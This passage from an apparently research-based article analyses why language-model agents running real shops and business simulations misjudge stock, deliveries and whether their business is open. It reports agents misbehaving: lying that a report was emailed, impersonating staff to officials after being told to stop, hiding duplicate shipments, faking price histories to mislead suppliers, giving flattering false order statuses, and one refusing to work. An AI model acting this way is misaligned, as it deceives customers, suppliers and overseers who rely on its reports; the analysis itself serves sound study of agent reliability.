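Some later claims look more like invented observations. The agent wrote that it had surrendered its assets to the FBI, and message 411 contains an "automated log entry" of a blocked attempt to access the business. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had programmed no way for the FBI to respond, so nobody can have accepted any assets. In the same message, the agent described $476 as "under attack", which makes little sense if the FBI already had the money. But it is hard to know whether the agent meant a mock database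 entry to report something that had happened.

A fourth reading is that the model was continuing a story it had begun to tell. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a dialogue agent to a performer in improvised theatre. At each point the model has a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than one chosen at the start, and what it writes next narrows the range. After a run of emails headed "urgent" and "final notice", a ruined owner fits the text much better than a calm shopkeeper who decides to look in the storeroom again.

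Sonnet's messages support this reading because they began as business emails and ended with something like a stage direction. An agent that meant to be silent would not have needed to describe its silence. Sonnet's FBI report also followed naturally from the premise that someone was stealing from a closed business. The story alone could explain the report, although Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News that the agent "has a sense of moral responsibility".

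However, theatrical writing does not show that the writer's beliefs are false. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a small wheeled robot in an office. In one trace, the model's text grew more theatrical as the robot repeatedly failed to return to its charger. The drama grew out of the model's true belief that the robot was failing to dock. Gemini even arrived at the truth about its delivery through its story.

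The story reading is better at explaining why Sonnet's belief lasted than how it began. The first failed restock can be explained by an agent mistaking an expected delivery date for an actual delivery, whether or not it was playing a dramatic character. By message 391, the agent had written so much about its business being dead that a sincere false belief and a well-sustained role would have produced the same refusals. We can't tell which it was from its actions, because it only sent emails and declined to work, as a character in the story would.

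Backlund and Petersson could have learned more by copying the run at message 391, removing the agent's claims about the closure from the copy and asking whether the business was open. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that were scheduling meetings. Hostile agents had repeatedly told them, falsely, that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where agents had accepted this, the researchers asked them again whether the participant was travelling. With the full conversation in view, 58 per cent of the answers were false. This fell to 2 per cent after the researchers removed a selected set of messages that supported the claim. When they removed only the most influential message, 50 per cent were still false, because the other messages were enough to sustain the belief.

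Sonnet's context was repetitive in the same way, since it kept restating that the business was dead each time it refused to continue. But others had misled the scheduling agents, while Sonnet was reading its own words, and a model might hold to its own words more or less firmly than to someone else's. Recovery is also possible after such repetition, as Gemini noticed the date on the email after writing hundreds of despairing messages.

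## Real shops: invented accounts, people and order statuses

In the 2025 simulation, software played everyone the agent dealt with. An agent in a real shop deals with customers who want to know where to pay and when their order will come, and with staff who can see the shelves. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put language models in charge of several such shops. Accounts of these trials describe agents inventing a payment account, colleagues, a meeting and a safety document. They contain almost no cases of an agent wrongly believing that stock had arrived, and no clear case of one wrongly believing that its business had closed.

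### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, write emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also kept notes on information such as its balance, because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. Andon Labs supplied the goods and sent people to restock the shelves.

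Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic does not reproduce the messages, so the agent may have had the right details, lost them and invented replacements, or it may never have had them. The first case would be a state-tracking error followed by an invention. "Unverified assumption" fits poorly in both cases, because the agent had nothing from which to infer an account name, whereas a due date gives an agent some reason to believe that a delivery has come.

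On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent responded as if offended and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

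The conversation with Sarah is an invented observation about the business, and an agent that relied on it would have expected restocking that nobody had arranged. The promise to deliver in person is also a state-tracking error, because the agent's instructions included the words "You are a digital agent" and the promise contradicted them.

The agent then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Both the meeting and the joke were invented. The agent gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop. Like Gemini 2.0 Flash in the simulation, Claudius recovered after noticing a date. But it relied on a false explanation to stop believing it was human, and a later reader of its notes could easily think the meeting was real.

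Anthropic and Andon Labs had misled the agent about some things. Its email tool could not send real emails, and they did not make it apparent that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. They had also told it that it was using email when it was using Slack. The agent discovered this, which gave it some reason to distrust its situation, but nothing in these deceptions suggested that Sarah existed or that the agent could wear a blazer. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The agent's own explanation does not help, because it relies on the invented meeting.

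Anthropic reports that the same agent successfully monitored its inventory and reordered products when they ran low, though it criticises the agent's pricing and its generosity with discounts.

### False order statuses on seven office machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies. Agents using six language models had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 in goods. Customers could place special orders through Slack. The agents sometimes gave them false information about the status of those orders, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025).

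According to the company, this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the agent's context window or when the agent fails to verify its claim with a tool. The first is a state-tracking error, and the second is an unverified assumption. The report does not indicate which is more common. It includes no exchange about an order's status, so readers cannot apply the log test to any particular case.

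Andon Labs considers most of these false statements unintentional, and notes that the agent usually apologises and corrects itself when challenged. The apology is weak evidence of this, because Andon Labs describes all its agents as very sycophantic in the same report. A sycophantic agent might apologise after an honest mistake, a lie, or even a correct answer. Rechecking the order records would be better evidence, but Andon Labs does not say whether the agents did so.

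One episode in the report resembles a phantom delivery, but with money instead of stock. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet agreed to sell a customer called Ben $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, so the purchase brought in no cash. But in an urgent message to Andon Labs, the agent described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" and gave the account balance as about $1,001. If the agent wrote this after accepting the credit as payment, it made a state-tracking error by counting money that had never arrived, even though its own earlier message showed that Ben was paying with credit. However, the excerpts are undated, and the balance could have come from a tool.

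An episode similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imagined shutdown occurred in a deployment where a Claude 4 Sonnet agent acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs handled by hand. When nobody at the company had responded for half an hour, the chief executive wrote in capital letters that payments were impossible to restore, customer operations annihilated and the foundation of its "empire" destroyed. The agent was right that nobody had responded, but it assumed without checking that the damage was permanent. This was a poor assumption, since people often take more than half an hour to answer a message.

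Still, this agent kept creating notes and tasks, most of them practically meaningless, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to work. This agent's language alone does not establish that it believed the business had ended. Andon Labs found that such language tends to escalate as agents write to themselves and to each other, and that in extreme cases the sense of urgency stops them using their tools efficiently. An agent in that state is less likely to make the check that would show its alarm is unfounded.

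### False statements without false beliefs

Andon Labs concedes that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. Its report includes three exchanges that show this difficulty and the kind of evidence that can help.

In one of them, an employee called Axel asked an agent using GPT-5 how it was interacting with Amazon. The agent described a nonexistent script that logged in to the company's account, put the product in the cart and stopped at the final button for a human to press. When Axel asked for details, it gave a name, five inputs and a checkout link that would expire after 15 minutes. Axel then accused it of lying and threatened to shut it down. The agent promised to "stop pre-staging" carts, which implied that it had been doing so.

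By the log test, this is an invented observation, since the agent reported actions it could not have performed. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5 believed its own account. The report does not show the model's reasoning, and the agent does not try to call the tool in the published exchange. A failed call would have suggested that it expected the script to exist. The excerpt also opens with a question that presupposes some kind of access to Amazon, so it does not show where the idea came from.

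Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs asked an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who on its team made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team with four roles and a documented review process. When Petersson asked for names, the model wrote in its reasoning, which is available, that it did not have any and should not fabricate real ones. It settled on "generic" names, told Petersson that the pricing lead was Alex Martinez, and named three of his colleagues.

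The model therefore knew that it was making up the names. It is less clear from its reasoning whether it believed the team existed. Petersson's question had assumed there was a team, and the report does not include the reasoning behind the agent's first answer. The model may have assumed that the team existed and knowingly invented only its members.

The difference between what the model believed and what it said is clearer in the third exchange. Petersson asked the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the model decided to assume that there was a report, but recognised that it did not have the file or any tool to fetch it. It then wrote: "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." The model told Petersson that it had retrieved the report and emailed it to him, and gave him a made-up link and a summary in which the inspector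 had found no fire hazards.

This one reply contained several kinds of falsehood. The model assumed without checking that the document existed. It invented the findings, although it had noted in its reasoning that it did not know the contents. Its claim about the email was false by its own account of what it could do. The log test classes both the findings and the email as invented observations, but only the reasoning can show whether the agent was sincere. Reasoning can be an after-the-fact justification, as experiments by Okcu and colleagues suggest, but the model had stated the truth before it wrote the reply, and that matters more here than when it made its decision.

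A statement the agent knows is false can still produce false beliefs. A colleague who trusted the GPT-5 agent might expect a full cart and find an empty one. The agent may also come to believe its own false message, as it might a false note, if the harness keeps its messages but discards its reasoning.

Andon Labs says almost all the deception it found consisted of making something up to please a customer. Some false order statuses may have the same cause, because customers would rather hear "it's on its way" than "I don't know". The company's two explanations, lost information and a missing check, account for the agent not knowing an order's status, but not for its failure to say so.

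### Luna and the San Francisco shop

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened in April. Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and hired the staff.

Luna told NBC News that it had ordered tea for the shop, although it had ordered none, and then wrote in an email that the shop did not sell tea. The claimed order is an invented observation, and the correction shows that Luna could have given the right answer. Yet in a later interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed tea first among the things the shop stocked. The shop may have started selling tea by then. If it had not, Luna had repeated an error it had already corrected in writing, which would be a state-tracking error.

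Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which Andon Labs had signed. The agent may have inferred this from its role. It told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, and owners normally sign leases. In Project Vend, Claude's instructions described it as the owner of the business. If Luna's instructions say something similar, its claim about the lease is closer to an unverified assumption than to an invented event.

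The attendance policy is a clearer case of lost information. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote a policy on lateness and later lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training for months, but did not apply its own rule until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. It then found the policy and recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out.

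Luna could find the policy when asked, so the text was still in storage. Luna had not retrieved it, just as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not read its summaries in the simulation. A larger store of notes would not have helped either agent. Luna needed something to prompt it to look up the policy, and in this case a human did so.

Reports also differ over why no staff were due to work on the day after the opening. The Next Web says that Luna lost the rota and then emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. According to Moneywise, Luna forgot to schedule anyone. Losing a rota would be a state-tracking error. If there never was one, Luna may have assumed that staff would come, or it may not have thought about the matter at all, in which case it held no particular false belief.

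Some of Luna's errors come from misreading what it sees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article in which Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover built into the shop's floor for a loose coaster in photographs and asks a clerk to remove it. None of the three explanations covers the first such mistake, because Luna did observe the object but misidentified it. If the clerk had explained what the object was, the later requests were state-tracking errors, but the quoted text does not show whether he had.

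### Mona and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an agent called Mona as manager. Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini. The company published an account of the café on 4 May. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes it at length on his blog, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* summarises it.

Many of Mona's problems involved stock. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it proposed the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona had apparently assumed, without asking the baristas, that the kitchen could cook eggs. It also tried to stop tomatoes spoiling by buying 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes. This was a bad plan rather than a mistake about how many tomatoes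 the café had.

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told AP (2026) that the ordering problems were probably due to Mona's limited context window. She said that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This is the reverse of a phantom delivery. The agent acts as if it never ordered goods that are already on their way, so it is likely to order them again.

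This explanation suits some of the purchases better than others. Four first-aid kits for a tiny café could well be one kit bought four times, but 6,000 napkins could be a single order by an agent with no sense of how many a café uses. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. Mona may have forgotten each order before placing the next, or remembered them all and failed to combine them. A list of the items in each order would help to tell which, since repeated items would suggest forgetting.

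AP reports that Mona sometimes bought far too much bread and on other days missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Forgotten orders cannot easily explain the shortages, because an agent that forgets its orders should buy too much. On the days it missed the deadlines, Mona may have lost track of the time or believed it had already ordered when it had not.

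Mona had switched to GPT-5.5 by June, when a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, said Mona now double-checked supplies down to the box. It also asked him why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. When the reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there were none because Mona had not ordered any. The article doesn't say whether both things happened on the same day, but if Mona asked about the buns when there were none, it was treating absent stock as available, much as the simulated agents had.

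Mona had also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, without working out that the driver would have no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. In GS1's terms, goods at a locked door have arrived but have not been received, so an agent that relied on the driver's arrival notice would be wrong about its stock. Mona is not reported to have made that mistake, but it had wrongly assumed that someone could take the delivery in.

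Mona gave the authorities two kinds of false information. Its application to the police for outdoor seating included a sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen. The police sent it back for revision. The sketch was an invented observation, though Mona may have thought it was a reasonable guess. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. It said it did this because officials would reply faster to a human, so it was evidently pretending, whereas Claudius seems to have sincerely believed it was human. After the company told Mona to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

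### Why phantom deliveries are rare in these reports

Part of the reason is that people, rather than a sub-agent, stock the shelves. In Project Vend, Andon Labs supplied and loaded the goods, so its staff knew what had arrived and could tell the agent if it asked for a restock a day early. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants restocking the shelves at Andon Market. One employee told Pirate Wires that his AI supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Luna could be wrong about the stockroom for days without affecting what customers find on the shelf.

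The same arrangement can leave the agent without information it needs. The clerk in the *IEEE Spectrum* article sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. If Luna then makes an assumption, it has at least tried to check first.

Customers and staff also ask questions that a simulated supplier would never ask. All three fabrications in the *Safety Report* are answers to questions from Andon Labs employees, and the questions to gpt-oss-20b assumed that the team or the document existed. An agent that tends to agree with people then has to contradict the question or invent what is missing. This explains the invented Sarah less well, since Anthropic does not mention anyone asking the agent whom it had spoken to.

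The scarcity of phantom deliveries in published accounts is poor evidence that they were rare in the shops. Andon Labs' staff could read almost every customer interaction on Slack, but not all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. They relied on other language models to review those, and these models saw only short stretches of the record and often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. Anyone who knows the company can spot a fictitious colleague in a Slack message, but a false belief about a shipment may appear only in a tool call, which someone has to compare with the order records. Even when staff noticed false order statuses, the report covered them in a few sentences with no example, while the shopping-cart script takes up more than a page.

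None of these accounts allows an estimate of how often agents hold false beliefs. The *Safety Report* gives no frequency more precise than "from time to time", and nobody has published how many statements about orders were correct. Full logs are not public either. A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions at Andon Market were made by humans and which by the AI. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, replied with a description of Luna's work. That description is weak evidence because its author, Luna, has also reported tea that it never ordered.

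The customers were also unusual. People at the office machines tried to fool or manipulate the agents several times a day at every site, which Andon Labs accepts may make the trials less realistic. That pressure probably produced some of the false statements, but the people who teased the agents also corrected them. An Andon Labs employee told Claudius that there was no Sarah, and a customer's doubts about the Happy Hour led that agent to ask for help. An agent with ordinary customers might invent less, but its inventions might go uncorrected for longer.

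Causes are hard to isolate because the companies kept changing the shops while they ran them. In Project Vend's second phase, weeks with a loss became rare, but by then Anthropic had changed the agent's software and opened more locations. In Stockholm, Grzelczak credited the switch from Gemini to GPT-5.5 for Mona's closer attention to stock, but the workload probably fell too, which would leave any model with less stock to lose track of. The café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring, according to AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, but had fewer than 10 purchases on most days by November, according to Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

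## Business simulations of 2026: what newer models get wrong about stock

Newer models still act on false beliefs about stock, but in the published cases these mistakes did far less damage than those in early 2025. The evidence comes from business simulations, several new in 2026 and much larger than a single vending machine. In a simulation, researchers can look up exactly where every item is, which nobody could do reliably in the shops in San Francisco and Stockholm. They can therefore tell whether a belief about stock was false, but not always whether the agent held it.

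### Restocking from a warehouse total

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, residential buildings, offices and commercial sites. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and has 180 simulated days to trade. The goods it orders go to a shared warehouse, and it must then send staff to load them into the machines, at 35 yuan per machine for each day they visit.

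This design removes most of what misled the models of early 2025. Deliveries come in before the agent's morning report, so an agent that assumes today's goods are already in the warehouse is usually right. The instructions state that goods in transit cannot go on a shelf, and the report lists expected arrivals and delayed orders. But the report gives only totals for the warehouse, so the agent has to use a free tool to check how much it has of a particular product.

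On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 49 restocking requests for seven machines. The simulator refused all of them because the warehouse did not have enough of the products requested. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, and it had another order in transit.

This is an unverified assumption by the log test, because the agent inferred from the total that it had enough of each product. A total can be misleading. In another Kimi K3 run, the warehouse held 2,158 units of a single product that had not sold for about a month, and the agent ordered 80 more.

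The 49 requests may also be a case of phantom delivery, if the agent wanted to load products that were still on their way. Shi and colleagues do not list what was in the order, but the agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which suggests that the order included at least some of those products.

In 2025, Backlund and Petersson suggested much the same response to a failed restock. Some agents had instead threatened suppliers or written to the FBI. The refusals cost Kimi nothing, because a refused request does not trigger a visit fee. Kimi probably lost some sales while it waited, and it might have found something else to load among the 4,701 units in the warehouse.

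Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a similar mistake and then repeated it. On day 163, it requested four units of a product in each of four places when the warehouse had only three units. After the refusals, it sent those three to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and then the same correction.

Remembering the earlier refusal would not have told the agent how many units it had on day 168. It had used up the three units on day 163, so any that it loaded on day 168 must have entered the warehouse since then. It needed to remember that its usual plan could require more units than were in stock, and to check the stock first.

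All 15 runs finished with more than the starting capital. Mean final assets ranged from 91,520 yuan for Kimi K3 to 309,350 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A simple stock-control program made 210,970 yuan, more than any run by the other four models. When it buys, the program takes account of both the stock it has and the orders it is waiting for. In its simplest form, the rule for each product is:

units to buy = target − units in hand − units on order

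The limit on loading is different:

units to load ≤ units in hand

In a hypothetical case, an agent has a target of 100 units, with 30 in the warehouse and 40 on the way. It should buy 30 more and can load at most 30. If it treats the 40 as already delivered, it will still buy the right amount but may try to load 70. If it forgets the 40, it will load correctly but buy 70, as Mona may have done in Stockholm. An agent's purchases can therefore be correct even when it wrongly believes that stock has arrived, and the error appears only when it restocks.

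The program also chose a better range of products than any of the models, so its success does not show how much money they lost through such errors. An agent with empty machines was also not necessarily wrong about its stock. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty on about a quarter of machine-days while suitable goods sat in the warehouse. It may have overlooked the goods or been saving on visit fees.

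### A supplier that charged for 150 packs and sent 103

The AutoVend agents got prompt and accurate refusals, but an agent that pays for goods it never receives may get no such correction. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, with five runs per model and ¥100,000 to start. The agents buy stock by negotiating with suppliers in a chat. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, and 30 of those charge for the whole order but send only 60 to 70 per cent of it.

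The agent has almost no way to recognise such a supplier before the first delivery. The supplier's prices are in the same range as honest suppliers' prices, and it makes concessions in negotiations at a similar pace. The language model that writes its messages has instructions to behave like an ordinary professional.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from a supplier called Vertex Supply. The supplier confirmed the order on 12 October. On 18 October, the agent received a notice that 103 packs had arrived. The agent had paid ¥16,800, including ¥5,264 for 47 packs that never came, so each pack it received effectively cost about ¥163.

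According to Fan and colleagues, the agent never checked the warehouse against its orders, and over the year it sent 17 orders to suppliers that delivered less than it had paid for. It evidently assumed that each order had arrived in full, which makes the 47 missing packs a phantom delivery.

Vertex Supply caused this belief by deceiving GPT-5.5 with a false confirmation, whereas the delivery dates in the 2025 simulation were true. GPT-5.5 therefore had good reason to expect 150 packs. But the belief lasted past 18 October only because GPT-5.5 did not compare 150 with 103, which it could have done from then on.

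"Unverified assumption" fits this better than "state-tracking error", although the log did contain the true count. If the agent had later tried to sell 150 packs, it would have lost track of a number it had seen. The published excerpt shows no such attempt, only that the agent received both numbers, six days apart, and never compared them.

No message gives the two quantities side by side, and the simulation does not show the agent its past deals again, so the agent had to remember or write down how much it had ordered. When the history reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes at least the oldest 60,000. GPT-5.5 averaged 57 deletions per run, but two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, so a full-year run probably had about 95, or one every four days. At that rate, the context held roughly the last four to eight days, and the October order may no longer have been in it. A note in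 the agent's permanent memory would have survived the deletions.

Claude Opus 4.6 once got a quote from Vertex Supply but never ordered from it. It may not have detected the fraud, since there was little to detect before a delivery. Over its five runs, Opus 4.6 spent an average of 15 per cent of its purchasing money with fraudulent suppliers of all kinds.

At least one model commented on whether an order was complete. While bargaining with an honest supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its last lot of 50 units had been "delivered complete". It may have counted the units, or it may have written this to get a better price.

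In the run with the missing ibuprofen, GPT-5.5 did check returns before reordering a smartphone from another supplier on 6 August. Customers had sent back none of the four phones sold so far, so it praised the product's clean return history and bought 20 more. That supplier sells only defective goods, but returns take three to seven days to arrive. Ten days later, half the units sold from the first lot were coming back. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, GPT-5.5 had relied on an accurate check made too early.

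In 35 of the 90 runs, the agent paid at least one supplier that sent incomplete or defective orders, and 16 of the 18 models did so at least once. Avoiding fraud was not enough for a model to make a lot of money. The table shows averages for some of the models.

| Model | Final assets | Spending with fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
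| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money even though almost a fifth of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent almost nothing on them and finished in the middle of the field. A successful shop can absorb the losses because, as Fan and colleagues point out, short-delivery suppliers still send most of the goods and overcharging suppliers stay within the range of honest prices.

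### Late, missing and duplicate goods in Vending-Bench 2

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to its 2025 simulation, it is harder for the agent to tell why stock is missing. Deliveries can be late or fail, suppliers may try to exploit the agent, and customers may demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. Even a trustworthy supplier can go out of business. Andon Labs also gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders.

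Waiting is therefore no longer always the right response to missing goods. In an invented example, 90 per cent of orders arrive on the due date, 5 per cent arrive up to three days late and 5 per cent never arrive. An order that has not arrived by the evening of the due date then has a 50 per cent chance of never arriving. If it is still missing three days later, it will never arrive. An agent could set a reminder for that day to stop waiting and find another supplier.

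The newest models cope well enough to make a profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances after a simulated year that began with $500:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

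There is still plenty of room for improvement, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

In some of these runs, the agent seems to have known what had arrived and taken advantage of it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent has to notice that it has received something twice to follow such a policy, so Grok probably had true beliefs about those shipments and misled its suppliers.

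Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed and calculated fake price histories to use against them. Andon Labs treats both as deception. A wrong statement about an agreement could, on its own, be a state-tracking error caused by a lost or confused memory, but it is hard to calculate a fake price history by accident.

Claude Fable 5.2 doubted whether the business was real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, relays a post in which Andon Labs reported that the model recognized it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about that test. It took a supplier's closure for a set-up and customer complaints for test questions. The model came 12th, bargaining weakly and placing orders too small to get wholesale prices.

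Fable was right that it was in a test, and the simulation includes suppliers who cheat or fail. Whether the closure was staged made no difference to the stock, because the supplier would send no more goods either way. Fable would have had a false belief about its business only if it had kept expecting deliveries from that supplier, and the article doesn't report that it did. Its small orders may have come from distrust, but they could equally have been ordinary bad trading.

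### Agents that gave up early

In these accounts, no newer model declared its business closed and refused to work, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. The nearest cases come from *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models in an online shop for 365 simulated days. Each model ran three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in all.

The shop keeps no stock. When a customer buys something, the shop orders it from a supplier, who sends it straight to the customer. An agent therefore cannot try to load goods that have not arrived, although a supplier's delay can still lead to a fine and a lower rating for the shop. RetailBench, another simulation from 2026, is closer to the original problem because it models a supermarket with its own stock and delayed deliveries. Shi and colleagues say it tests whether an agent gathers evidence, acts on it and follows up later.

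In one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It could have acted in each of the remaining 523 half-day periods, but it did nothing in 355 of them and acted in the other 168. Shi and colleagues call this premature abandonment, because the agent still had useful things it could do. The effects resemble those of falsely believing the business has closed, but this agent was pessimistic about a shop it apparently knew was open.

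Qwen3.7-Max made a clearer mistake about the state of its business. On day 282, it treated day 285 as the end of the run and stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained. It corrected the error after day 285 passed. This was a state-tracking error, assuming the agent had been told the correct date.

Qwen's belief was easier to disprove than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imagined shutdown because it included a date. Qwen lost only a few days of normal trading to the mistake. Qwen3.7-Max in that harness had the highest average final assets of any model in the study, but it made only 27 per cent as much as three people with no experience of online selling.

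A false belief can last much longer if no event contradicts it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would bring more customers to the rest, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. This mistake was about how the market worked rather than the state of the business, but Opus, like GPT-5.5 with its short deliveries, got no message showing the error. By contrast, Kimi K3 learned that its products were missing as soon as it tried to load them, and Qwen found out within days that the year had not ended.

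In E-Commerce Bench, 10 of the 90 runs really did end in bankruptcy, which happens after the agent's bank balance has been negative for ten mornings in a row. Across all runs, agents began 177 days overdrawn, and on 66 of those days they could have covered the shortfall by transferring money from their sales account. Some may have believed they had less money than they did, while others may have known about the money but forgotten that it did not count toward their bank balance until they transferred it.

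### Why balances and excerpts do not give a rate

A high final balance is evidence that an agent did not spend long wrongly believing its business had closed, since an agent that stopped trading in its first month could not have made $10,000. An average balance is weaker evidence, because good runs can offset a bad one. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, but one of those runs could have ended with just $500 if the other five averaged about $10,980.

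Smaller errors are even harder to detect from balances. Kimi K3's 49 refused requests incurred no fees, so an accountant would have no reason to suspect them from the final balance. Short deliveries do cost money, but other decisions can easily outweigh the loss. If each of GPT-5.5's 17 orders from short-delivery suppliers had lost ¥5,264, the total would have been about ¥89,000, roughly an eighth of the model's average final assets. A better choice of products could make up for that loss.

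Log excerpts show what kinds of mistake are possible, but researchers choose them because something went wrong. Shi and colleagues state that their AutoVend cases do not establish how common such failures are. The cases show impossible restocking requests in at least two of the 15 runs, but it is unknown how many other runs had them.

Counting every refusal would help, and the simulator already gives a reason for each one, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a single error. Kimi's behaviour on day 170 could count as 49 bad requests, one bad plan or one bad day out of 180. The eight refusals GLM-5.3-Flash received could count as one mistake made twice.

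Not every refusal reflects a false belief, either. AutoVend doesn't penalize refused requests, so an agent that is unsure of its stock could make a crude check by requesting what it wants and seeing what the simulator accepts. A count of refusals would also miss any agent that assumed its goods had arrived and happened to be right, even though it made the same unverified assumption as an agent whose goods were late.

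The records from E-Commerce Bench have a similar limitation. Of the 1,141 deals that agents made with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice in the same run. Fan and colleagues count a repeat order the same way whether the agent placed it before or after the first delivery, but only an agent that had already received the goods could have noticed that some were missing. The figure of 943 therefore doesn't measure how often agents failed to notice that a supplier had cheated them.

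## Controlled experiments on elapsed time and goods on order

When a restock fails in a business simulation, it is rarely clear which ability the agent lacked. To handle a delivery, the agent must notice that time has passed, recognise when an old observation may no longer hold, and count goods still on order. Researchers have tested each of these abilities separately, often with tasks unrelated to shops. In several experiments, models had the right information but did not use it.

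### Deciding when to check again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize when an earlier tool result may be out of date. For example, an agent that counted cans on Monday should normally count them again on Friday before promising any to a customer, but it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth twice. The paper's dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each ending with a question that an earlier tool result appears to answer. The agent can answer at once or call the tool again. The 76 scenarios range from published regulations, which seldom change, to stock markets, which can change within seconds.

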